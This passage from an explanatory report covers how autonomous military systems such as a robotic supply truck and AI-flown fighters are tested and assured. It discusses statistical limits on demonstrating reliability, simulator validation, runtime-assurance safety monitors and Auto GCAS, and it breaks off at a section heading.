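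Engineers could also combine two separately developed detectors. As with the software and its driver, the second protects soldiers well only if it fails independently of the first. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability they consider, and that experience with separately written programs gives reason not to assume it. Independence is even more doubtful for neural networks. The National Academies report that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others trained on different data, so an enemy who defeats one detector may defeat both.

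Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the available kinds of evidence. They argued that demonstrating very high dependability is more often the obstacle than achieving it. A program may well be good enough for its task even if no one can show this in advance. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

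According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The truck is still worth testing despite these arguments. A limit of one death per million hours is 10,000 times looser than the requirement in Butler and Finelli's example, and it falls in the range they call moderate reliability. Testing up to that limit is extremely expensive but possible. Showing that the truck is no worse than a human driver would take four trucks 500 days, or 50 trucks 40 days. An army that plans to buy thousands of trucks could easily do either.

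### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The rule of three does not account for what the developers already know about the truck, which may include proofs about the brake code, simulation results and years of experience with a similar truck. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, and the Department of Defense recommends it for testing autonomous systems. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test and updates these probabilities as results come in.

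Suppose the analyst believes that the detector either works, with one fatal failure per million hours, or has a serious flaw that causes one per 1,000 hours. Earlier evidence makes the analyst 90 per cent confident that it works. A truck with a flawed detector has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 hours without a failure. If the truck does get through them, the probability that the detector is flawed falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, after a test of 3,000 hours instead of three million.

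Most of that saving comes from assuming that the true rate can't lie between the two. Suppose the analyst assigns half of the original 10 per cent probability to a milder flaw that causes one death every 10,000 hours. A truck with this flaw has a 74 per cent chance of passing the same test, so a pass lowers the probability of the flaw only from 5 to 4 per cent. A truck with the flaw would be a hundred times as dangerous as the army intended.

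Prior evidence can therefore replace test hours only if it bears on the failures that the short test would miss. It must also apply to the same operating conditions and to the same software, or software similar enough to justify the comparison. A proof about the brake code, for example, is not evidence about how the system handles prone soldiers. The analyst should fix the starting probabilities before seeing the test results, and should not count the same simulation as both prior knowledge and a test. An independent reviewer who can challenge those probabilities is useful, because a developer who starts out 99.9 per cent confident will still be confident after a short test, whatever its result.

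Littlewood and Strigini also considered this reply, and accepted that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers establish a higher level of dependability, but not one high enough for the most extreme requirements. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still thought that no one could soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels that engineers can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

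### The Pentagon's guidebook as a testing programme

The Department of Defense wrote its 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems mainly for government test teams that are independent of the developer. The guidebook is advisory and matches 15 testing challenges to 29 methods. It does not cover decision aids that do not act physically, or human-operated systems with a few automated tasks. It was published without its planned chapter on test ranges and tools.

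The central problem in testing is the number of possible situations. Weather, terrain, clutter, teammates and threats can combine into billions or trillions of scenarios. Even for the supply truck, ten factors with eight settings each would give about 1.1 billion. Testers cannot run them all, but they can choose runs that together include every pair of settings at least once. With ten factors of four settings each, a few dozen runs are enough. Those runs would reveal a detector that fails on prone soldiers at dusk, but could miss one that fails only when the soldiers are also in tall grass.

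The Department of Defense therefore has testers alternate between live tests and a combination of simulation and mathematical analysis, which covers many situations cheaply. Live tests cover fewer situations but include real conditions and hardware, such as dust and brakes, so testers use them to check whether the simulation was right. They use the results of each round to decide what to examine in the next.

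*Surrogates* are cheaper or better-understood platforms that carry the same autonomy software and are used for tests between the simulator and the finished system. For an uncrewed fighter, the guidebook describes a progression from a simulated aircraft to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the intended aircraft. The truck's developers might start with a pickup. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops from full speed in 4 metres, while the loaded truck needs 8. Tests on the pickup could show that the planner chooses sensible paths, but if the developers used the pickup's stopping distance for the truck, the truck would brake too late and hit a dummy.

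Testers can also combine real and simulated elements in one trial, which the military calls *live, virtual and constructive* testing. In a virtual element, a real person operates a simulated system, and in a constructive element, the people are simulated as well. For example, a real truck could drive along an empty track while a computer inserts soldiers into its camera images. Testers can then simulate a crowd crossing in front of the truck without endangering anyone, although the realism of the test depends on the quality of the inserted images.

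An *adversarial test* adds an opponent who looks for weaknesses. For the truck, a team playing the enemy might jam the radio, put out dummies to halt a convoy, or paint a rock to look like clear ground. The results depend on how well the team imagines what an enemy would do. The Aegis tests of the 1980s imitated an enemy poorly because the threats were predictable.

*Boundary search* concentrates tests near the conditions where safe behaviour becomes unsafe. Suppose a simulated soldier steps onto the track somewhere between 0 and 64 metres ahead of a truck. A tester first tries 32 metres, then 16 if the truck stops in time or 48 if it does not. Six runs that keep halving the range locate the boundary to within a metre, whereas most random trials would fall far from it. This method works only if the truck is safe at every distance beyond the boundary. It would miss a detector that also fails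 between 40 and 42 metres, where one camera's view ends and another's begins. Software tools for boundary search use statistical methods to look for outliers and sudden changes across many factors at once.

In a *failure-path test*, engineers cause a fault on purpose. They cut the radio while the truck is moving, unplug a camera, fill the computer's memory, or feed the planner random data. Then they check that the truck detects the fault, reports it clearly, records it, and either recovers or degrades in a controlled way. Stopping is not always the right response to a lost radio link, because an enemy could then use a jammer to halt a convoy under artillery fire.

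Testing ends with a certificate for particular tasks, much as a licence allows a new driver to drive a car but not a bus. The truck might first earn approval to drive on an empty track by day, then among soldiers who have trained with it, and later at night. Testers score whether the system performs a complete task well enough, and they withhold approval for tasks where they have too little evidence. Certifying one task at a time helps because evidence for a narrow claim is easier to collect. Scoring complex decisions still involves judgement, however. Soldiers also do not always respect the limits of a certificate, and a commander who runs out of water at midnight will be tempted to send a truck approved only for daytime. The Department of Defense notes that the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was meant for stationary targets such as buildings, until crews who needed to hit moving vehicles worked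 out how to use it against them.

The guidebook also recommends plotting failures over time, as in a reliability growth model, and using the curve to estimate when a system will be good enough. That is reasonable while failures are frequent. If the truck's misses fall from one in 100 encounters to one in 500 and then one in 1,000, a manager can sensibly predict the next few months. Butler and Finelli's objection applies to extending the same curve to one in a million, and the guidebook warns that most such models do not account for changes in the environment.

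Complete testing before fielding is often impossible, and many of the failures with the worst consequences are very rare. The Department of Defense therefore wants testing to continue after a system enters service, with monitoring, realistic exercises and teams that attack the system. Soldiers in the field then supply many of the operating hours that testers could not, and that the rule of three requires to show that failures are rare. The first months of service are therefore partly an experiment on the troops, which is a good reason to begin with the easiest tasks.

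### Checking the simulator

With enough computers, a simulator can simulate three million hours of operation overnight. A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world, and whether that bound holds in the real world depends on how closely the two resemble each other. Engineers call the difference between them the *reality gap*.

Testers measure how closely a simulator matches reality by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on the range, preferably with the exact software that the truck will carry, and comparing the results. The Department of Defense asks them to compare the variability as well as the average. Suppose the simulated truck takes an average of 8.0 metres to stop from full speed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the real truck takes an average of 8.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The averages almost agree, but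 if the distances follow a bell curve, the simulated truck practically never needs more than 10 metres, while the real one does in about one stop in ten. A tester who compared only the averages would accept the simulator and badly underestimate the risk to soldiers standing between 8 and 10 metres away.

The gap can also come from something the simulator leaves out. Say the simulated truck misses one soldier in 100,000, and the simulation contains no dust. In reality dust is present in 2 per cent of encounters, and the truck then misses one soldier in 100. Its overall rate is

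0.98 × 1/100,000 + 0.02 × 1/100 ≈ 1/4,800,

about 21 times what the simulator predicted. Running the simulation for longer would make the prediction more precise without bringing it any closer to the truth.

Some gaps between simulation and reality are less obvious. The popular game engines Unity and Unreal handle rotations differently, which makes it harder to connect simulated and real systems. Decision software designed to run in real time may behave differently when the simulator speeds it up. If developers train the detector on images from the same graphics program that produces the test scenes, it will probably recognise simulated soldiers better than real ones.

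Simulators are least well validated in the situations where testers need them most. Testers can repeatedly compare real and simulated stops on a dry track, but nobody will drive a truck through panicking soldiers under mortar fire to check a simulation of it. Trusting the simulator in such cases means extrapolating from easier ones. Testers can reduce the risk by using their limited live runs near the boundaries the simulator has identified, rather than on easy cases.

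The Department of Defense prefers independent, government-owned simulations because they are separate from the developer's goals. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools instead of having each programme build its own. Shared tools would accumulate more validation data than any single programme could collect, but an error in them, such as a failure to model dust, would distort the results of every programme that used them.

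### Generating rare scenarios automatically

Most simulated encounters are uneventful, so random sampling is a slow way to find failures. *Automatic domain randomisation* improves on this by using a program to vary the light, weather, terrain, sensor noise and position of objects far more widely than testers could by hand. The program can vary only the settings people have given it, so if it has one for soldiers' walking speed but none for their posture, it will never produce a prone soldier.

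Language models may help write test scenarios because they have general knowledge of the world, such as that people under fire lie down. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a program that uses them on a laptop, so sensitive data stays in the building. A language model receives the requirements for the system under test, along with descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and writes a scenario in a structured text format. An independent second model criticises the scenario so that the first can refine it. A simulator then runs the scenario and measures what happens. If the result is an *edge case*, a rare situation at the limits of the operating conditions, the program creates similar scenarios to explore the problem. Otherwise it tries something new. Finally, it groups the scenarios by result and theme so that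 engineers can see which conditions trigger a failure.

Hodge and colleagues report that their method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than the baseline methods did. They contrast it with evolutionary search, which mutates scenarios at random and needs extensive configuration, and with reinforcement learning, which needs very long training and a carefully designed reward. The work concerned autonomous robots in general, not military vehicles. It is an open question how well the method would work when an enemy is deliberately trying to create unfamiliar situations.

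A scenario found in simulation can be useful even if the simulator is crude. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which a low-fidelity simulation uncovered faults in a robot's navigation system. If a simulated truck drives over a prone soldier, testers can lay a dummy on a real track and find out within an hour whether the real truck does the same.

The method cannot directly supply a failure rate. Suppose the truck fails in 300 of 1,000 generated scenarios with prone soldiers. That does not mean it fails in 30 per cent of encounters, because the program searches for scenarios that cause failures. If one soldier in 500 is prone, these failures contribute 0.3 × 1/500, or about one strike in 1,700 encounters. The figure of one in 500 has to come from another source, such as exercises or combat records, and any error in it changes the result in proportion. Because the generated scenarios are not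 a random sample of encounters, the rule of three cannot be applied directly to them either, however many the truck completes without failure.

### The X-62A trials

The best-known flight trials of AI in a fighter used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began flying machine-learning software on it in December 2022. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, and the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and moved to nose-to-nose engagements, coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (about 1,900 kilometres per hour). DARPA announced the results in April 2024.

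Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it is an imperfect measure of unsafe behaviour because a pilot's decision to intervene also depends on how much risk that pilot will tolerate. The trials are also evidence about the AI together with its pilots and other flight safeguards, and a fielded uncrewed aircraft would lack the independent protection of a pilot on board.

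The trials showed that AI could fly close combat manoeuvres in a real aircraft within safety rules, and that a team could revise flight-critical software quickly between flights. Early on, the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that his team had found no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulations, as expected given the reality gap. Officials did not disclose who won the dogfights.

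The 21 flights are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if the software had stayed the same and every flight had been free of unsafe outcomes, they would only have ruled out failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight. But an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code changed per flight, so the last version had flown far fewer than 21 times. The trials therefore do not prove that such software is safe enough to fly without a pilot aboard, though this is no criticism of a research programme meant to learn and improve.

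### Uncrewed combat aircraft

When an aircraft has no pilot, testers need another way to recover it, and the handover itself can be a hazard. The Department of Defense describes a team that applied STPA before the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, the team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some procedures for passing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate, and the manoeuvre for returning control to a person might not have been safe. Engineers can explore riskier behaviour when a monitor can take over, provided that they examine the takeover as carefully as the rest of the test.

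The Air Force's two prototypes for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted fighters first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The YFQ-42A had been in flight testing for about seven months before an autopilot error caused the April 2026 crash, which illustrates how a fault can have no effect until certain conditions trigger it.

A YFQ-42A later fired a missile at a digital target in a test that combined live and simulated elements. Such a shot can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the fire-control links work, but it gives little evidence about whether the system would pick out the right aircraft in a crowded sky. One shot is also too few for the rule of three, and the exact calculation for a single success rules out only failure probabilities above 95 per cent.

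Uncrewed aircraft allow bolder testing. CNAS argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety policies because a crash without a crew endangers money and schedules more than lives. That argument holds over an empty range but is much weaker for an uncrewed supply truck, which operates among people on foot.

### After an update or a new enemy tactic

A software update weakens earlier test results because they were obtained with the old version. Suppose the developers add pictures of prone soldiers to the training data and retrain the detector. The new version recognises prone soldiers, but retraining has also changed its other outputs, and it now misses men in rain capes. The old version's 60,000 error-free encounters could not have revealed this fault.

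Frequent updates limit what failure-free testing can establish. If an army updates its trucks every month, 100 trucks running continuously will collect 73,000 hours on each version. If no failures occur in that time, the result supports a claim of at most one failure in about 24,000 hours, which is far weaker than one in a million hours. To support a stronger claim, the army can update less often, test more trucks, or justify carrying evidence over from one version to the next.

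*Regression testing* provides some of those reasons. Engineers rerun earlier tests on the new version to check that what worked before still works. If they kept the sensor recordings from 60,000 encounters, they can play them through the new detector in a few hours and compare its outputs with the old ones. This restores much of the lost evidence, but only for the detector.

Replaying recorded data is less useful for testing the truck as a whole. If the new version brakes earlier, the truck would be in a different place a second later, and its cameras would see something that is not in the recording. Engineers need a simulator or a new drive to test that. A fixed set of tests also loses value with repeated use, because developers who see the failures will fix exactly those cases until the detector is in effect fitted to the tests. The Department of Defense advises keeping test data separate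 from training data and refreshing it as conditions and threats change. It also advises including deliberate fault tests in the regression set, to catch a new version that can no longer handle a failed camera.

Engineers can retest less if the software's structure limits what a change can affect. *Code isolation* keeps safety-critical programs separate from the rest, so a new cargo list needs only a brief check, while a change to the brakes needs a full one. The case for less retesting is strongest where engineers have proved the separation, as they did for the partitions on DARPA's quadcopter. Isolation does not help with a retrained detector, because all of it is safety-critical.

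An enemy can make test results less applicable by changing the conditions, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the truck has completed 60,000 clean encounters, and the enemy then lays smoke across the track in one encounter out of ten. If the truck misses one soldier in 100 in smoke, its overall rate could be about one strike in 960 encounters, even though the old limit of one in 20,000 still holds in clear air. Regression tests would all pass, because none of them includes smoke. Only new tests in smoke can address this, and the earlier encounters don't count towards them. By the rule of three, showing that the truck misses at most one soldier in 1,000 in smoke takes 3,000 clean encounters in smoke.

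Systems that continue to learn in service combine both problems, because each day's experience can change the software and an enemy may have supplied that experience. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, including good ground. Such a system can also forget its training for rare but important situations if it mostly meets ordinary ones. A supply truck that usually passes people standing up, for example, might forget its training for a soldier lying on the track. A test result therefore describes the software only as it was when tested. An army can avoid this by freezing the software between tested updates, but a vehicle that gets stuck on branches then can't learn to avoid them until the next update.

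## Safety monitors that take control from unsafe software

Retesting after every update would matter less if a small program that never changed could stop the truck whenever the large program was about to cause harm. Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*. A safety monitor watches a less trusted controller and hands control to a trusted fallback when the system nears a safety limit. The evidence for safety then rests mostly on the monitor and the fallback, which can be small enough for engineers to review line by line or even prove correct. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, points out that checking these parts gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't need to repeat the checks when they change the controller.

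### How the parts work together

On the truck, the less trusted controller consists of the person detector and the path planner. Ten times a second, it proposes a command for the motor, steering and brakes. The monitor is the bumper scanner, which has its own processor and measures the truck's speed and the distance to the nearest object.

To decide whether to switch, the monitor calculates where the truck would be and how fast it would be going if it carried out the proposed command for the next tenth of a second. If full braking could still stop the truck in time from there, the monitor lets the command through unchanged. If not, the fallback takes over, and on this truck it only applies the brakes as hard as possible.

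Designers must also decide when the controller gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as it no longer detects danger, while a *latched* one waits for a further condition, such as a person pressing a button. If a soldier in front of the stopped truck drops flat below the scanner's beam, an unlatched system lets the truck drive on. A latched system keeps the truck stopped, but somebody has to release it after every stop, even when the scanner has only detected tall grass.

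This design comes from the *Simplex architecture*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the mid-1990s for industrial computer systems that had to stay dependable while their software changed. In 2017, the standards body ASTM published the first standard for using it in uncrewed aircraft.

### The fallback needs room to work

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that merely obey the safety limit from safe states, in which the fallback can keep the system within the limit from that moment on. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no braking system can stop it in time. Runtime assurance therefore works only if the fallback can keep the system safe from every state in which it may take control.

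The fallback must also end in a state the system can remain in. A truck can stand still with its brakes on, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback might end with it circling over empty ground. A spacecraft's fallback might end in an orbit that avoids nearby objects.

Engineers can work out the safe states in advance and store them as a region, which leaves the monitor little to calculate. This is often impossible for complicated vehicles because too many quantities vary at once. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the vehicle's current state, many times a second, and check that it ends safely. Simulation takes more computing power, and its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go, but it is easier to adapt when the vehicle or its surroundings change.

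### Fifteen metres on a dry track

Suppose the army fits the truck with stronger brakes, which slow it by 5 metres per second squared, and raises its top speed to 10 metres per second. The brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the monitor acts, and the scanner's distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 metres. The monitor must act at

switching distance = v²/(2a) + v × delay + sensing error = 10²/(2 × 5) + 10 × 0.3 + 2 = 15 metres,

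where v is the speed and a is the braking. If it acts at 14 metres and the scanner has overestimated the distance by the full 2 metres, the truck hits the soldier.

Rain increases the braking distance, which is the largest term. If a wet track halves the truck's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10, and the switching distance rises to 25 metres. A monitor still set to 15 metres would work as designed, and a proof that it always acts at that distance would still be valid, but in the worst case the truck would reach the soldier at about 7 metres per second.

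| Track and speed | Braking (m) | Delay (m) | Sensing error (m) | Monitor must act at (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 10 m/s | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Wet, 10 m/s | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Wet, 7 m/s | 9.8 | 2.1 | 2 | 13.9 |

The designers could set the monitor for the wettest track at all times, but the truck would then make many unnecessary stops on dry tracks. They could lower the speed limit in rain, as in the last row of the table, if the truck can reliably detect rain. Or the truck could measure its braking at every stop and update the calculation, although the first stop after a cloudburst would still rely on a measurement made before the rain.

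The 15-metre switching distance is also based on the soldier standing still. The truck takes 2.3 seconds to stop, and a soldier walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers about 3.5 metres in that time, which raises the switching distance to 18.5 metres. If he steps out from behind a wall 5 metres ahead, no monitor can stop the truck in time from full speed. The truck would have to pass the wall at no more than about 4 metres per second to stay within the safe states. The monitor's designers therefore have to make assumptions about how people move as well as about brakes.

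### Braking gradually

A plain switch leaves the controller alone until the last moment and then brakes fully. If the system is unlatched, the truck may brake, slow down, return control, speed up and brake again, which wears out the brakes and shakes the cargo. *Control barrier functions* offer a smoother method. The designers define a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. For the truck, h can be the distance to the soldier minus the distance needed to stop. At every moment the commands must satisfy

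dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive number that the designers choose. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. It therefore never becomes negative.

This example uses a γ of 1 per second and ignores the delay and the sensing error. At 10 metres per second the truck needs 10 metres to stop, so when it is 30 metres from the soldier the margin is 20 metres. Holding that speed reduces the margin by 10 metres per second, and the rule allows a reduction of 20, so the command goes through. If the truck is still moving at that speed 15 metres from the soldier, the margin is 5 metres and it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. At 10 metres from the soldier it must brake fully. A program that applies this rule picks the permitted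 command closest to the one the controller proposed. A larger γ lets the truck drive for longer before the program intervenes, but makes the intervention more abrupt.

The rule is useful only if the vehicle can always carry out at least one command that satisfies it. If the designers assume stronger brakes than the truck has, the program will at some point command harder braking than the truck can manage. The main difficulty of the method is finding a large set of states from which this never happens. One approach derives the set from a known fallback manoeuvre, and *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form solution for barrier functions of this kind.

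### The ground-collision system on US fighters

The best-documented military example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control from a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. He could not hear the recorded altitude warning, the recorded instruction to pull up, or his instructor shouting three times over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

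The pilot is the less trusted controller here. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is certain to clear the ground. This is the only manoeuvre the system uses on the F-16, so engineers could check it thoroughly beforehand. Pilots recognise it because they have learned to fly it themselves.

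The system's designers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put collision prevention last because they worried about how pilots would react. One designer told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected.

In a 1995 study of when an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the pilots' choices and ratings to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. At 400 knots an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time, so the system leaves very little room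 for error in its map or its position.

The other requirements also limit when it acts. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and whenever a system it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the whole system off.

The same logic applies to the truck. Suppose the scanner stops it needlessly in one encounter out of 100, and the controller makes an error that requires a stop in one out of 1,000. At 30 encounters a day, the soldiers see a needless stop about every three days and a useful one about once a month. Ten needless stops for every useful one would tempt many units to tape over the scanner. Some systems can tolerate such a ratio. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where a needless reopening delays passengers by a few seconds. A needless stop on a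 road under enemy observation could do much more harm.

### Counting the saves

Air Combat Command reports that the Auto GCAS flight tests, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate of at most about one in 560 recoveries under similar conditions. The Air Force began using the system operationally in 2014, and by 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s.

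Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force, credits it on its *Auto GCAS* page with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The page is undated and parts of it go back to 2019, but no newer official total for the F-16 appears to be public. The number of people saved already exceeds an earlier official projection, which DefenceTalk reprinted, that the system would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the aircraft.

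The number of F-22 saves depends on what counts as a save. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. The Safety Center told Popular Science that in two other incidents, over a Nevada range, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. Nobody can test whether a pilot would have woken in time without the software. There is little doubt that it saved the Arizona student, but the total still depends on judgements about individual incidents. A comparison of ground collisions per flying hour before and after installation would be better evidence.

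Auto GCAS has performed well enough that the military is installing it on more aircraft. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Losses it did not prevent

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent one kind of accident, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26 per cent of aircraft losses to such collisions. Even a perfect system would therefore not prevent about three-quarters of aircraft losses.

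Auto GCAS also needs the aircraft's position. *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) describes how an F-16 on a training flight from Kunsan, South Korea, lost its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit and then the backup in bad weather on 11 December 2023. The pilot ejected safely, and the aircraft was destroyed. Auto GCAS probably could not have helped, because a terrain map is of little use when the aircraft's position is unknown.

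Another F-16 crash in South Korea began with a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that essential systems started to fail in less than 30 seconds, including the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS itself. The pilot lost both the instruments that show the horizon and the system meant to protect a disoriented pilot, apparently because of the same electrical fault. Investigators could not determine the cause of the fault.

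Designers had little choice but to make the system stand down after a fault. With a false reading of which way is up, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Standing down follows the "do no harm" rule, but it means that the protection can disappear just when the pilot is in most trouble.

### AI as the rescuer

More recent trials use automatic takeover for harder problems. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes Have Remy, a project in which AI is meant to steer a fighter away from surface-to-air missiles, much as Auto GCAS steers it away from the ground. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that test pilots have used AI aboard an experimental jet to evade a simulated missile.

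Here the AI is the fallback that takes control, whereas it is usually the part being monitored. In theory, the fallback can be untrusted. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which it only proposes escape paths, a trusted monitor checks each one, and the vehicle keeps the last path that passed in case the next one fails. This works well for avoiding a hillside, which doesn't move, but a missile turns to follow the aircraft, so a path that was safe a second ago may not be safe now. One successful evasion of a simulated missile shows that the idea can work, but it is almost no evidence of how often it would.

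Garmin's Autoland, a useful civil comparison, takes over a light aircraft when the pilot stops responding and lands it at a nearby airport. Its first real use came in December 2025 near Denver, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure and controllers could not reach them. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the aircraft's owner as saying that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to resume control if the system malfunctioned. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that this is still the only recorded activation outside testing. One success is weak evidence of how reliably the system lands. The absence of recorded false takeovers, which the designers of Auto GCAS feared most, is more informative because the fleet is so large.

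### One in a million, or one in ten thousand

Suppose the truck's controller fails to avoid a soldier once in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor misses a soldier once in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This is right only if the failures are independent, as with the driver in the cab. Dust can blind the scanner and the cameras together. If the monitor misses a tenth of the situations that defeat the controller, the rate is

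1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

which is a hundred times worse. The monitor can still have an overall miss rate of one in 1,000, as the counts for a million encounters show.

| In one million encounters | Independent failures | Shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fails, monitor also misses (strike) | 1 | 100 |
| Controller fails, monitor stops the truck | 999 | 900 |
| Controller works, monitor would have missed | 999 | 900 |
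| Both work | 998,001 | 998,100 |

The controller and the monitor each fail 1,000 times in both columns, so testing them separately gives the same results and cannot show which column describes the truck.

To learn the difference, testers need situations in which the controller fails. By the rule of three, showing that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of these failures requires 3,000 of them without a miss, which would take about three million encounters at the controller's failure rate. Testers can save time by replacing the controller with a program that always drives straight on. But if they then send the truck at ordinary standing dummies in clear air, they measure only the monitor's performance in easy cases. They should collect the situations in which the detector failed, in simulation and on the range, and test the monitor on those.

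Designers can also remove causes of failure that the monitor shares with the software it checks. The truck's monitor could have its own battery, so that it keeps working if the truck loses power as the F-16 did after take-off. It could also have its own sensor, which helps most if it works on a different principle, as a radar that penetrates dust would. Shared assumptions are the hardest cause to remove. If the team that forgot prone soldiers in the training pictures also mounts the scanner, it may well mount it too high to detect them. Both devices would then miss a prone soldier, even though they share no parts.

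An enemy can deliberately create a common cause of failure, for example by laying smoke. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, Auto GCAS relies on GPS, and armies routinely jam GPS. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Software-Defined Defence* that engineering methods proven in cars, factories and energy networks still need validation under hostile conditions. For a safety monitor, that means testing whether an enemy can make it miss a danger or trigger its fallback at will, since the enemy could use the fallback to attack the system.

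### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Braking is an attractive fallback because it is simple and a parked truck is usually safe. A truck parked under shellfire may not be, and one that stops on a narrow track also blocks every vehicle behind it. Designers could instead make the truck drive to cover at walking pace, but it would have to find cover and avoid soldiers running to the same place. To do that, it would need the same detector that the monitor was meant to guard against. Each improvement makes the fallback harder to verify, and eventually the fallback needs its own monitor.

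A compromise is to keep the fallback simple and let people choose among a few versions. Before a mission, the commander might set the truck either to stop for any obstacle, or to slow to 2 metres per second and stop only for objects very close ahead. At that speed the switching distance on a dry track is 3 metres, so tall grass further off would not stop it. But the truck would spend longer under fire, and the commander would have to accept that risk knowingly.

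Fallbacks can also conflict. A drone may carry one monitor that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it inside a permitted area. If both limits are near, the pull-up that clears a hill may carry the drone out of the permitted area. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if that may break another limit. A single program that weighs all the dangers together can find better manoeuvres, but takes much more money and time to develop.

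A safety monitor should sometimes do nothing when it detects a danger. The uncrewed boat that capsized its towboat was following a rule to keep 80 metres from other objects, which is the kind of rule a safety monitor enforces. Hobbs and colleagues recommend an *interlock monitor* that blocks a manoeuvre when it would be dangerous, for example when one robot is physically attached to another. An interlock that detected the tow rope, or a switch that the crew set before towing, would probably have prevented the accident.

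### Hazards without a measurable edge

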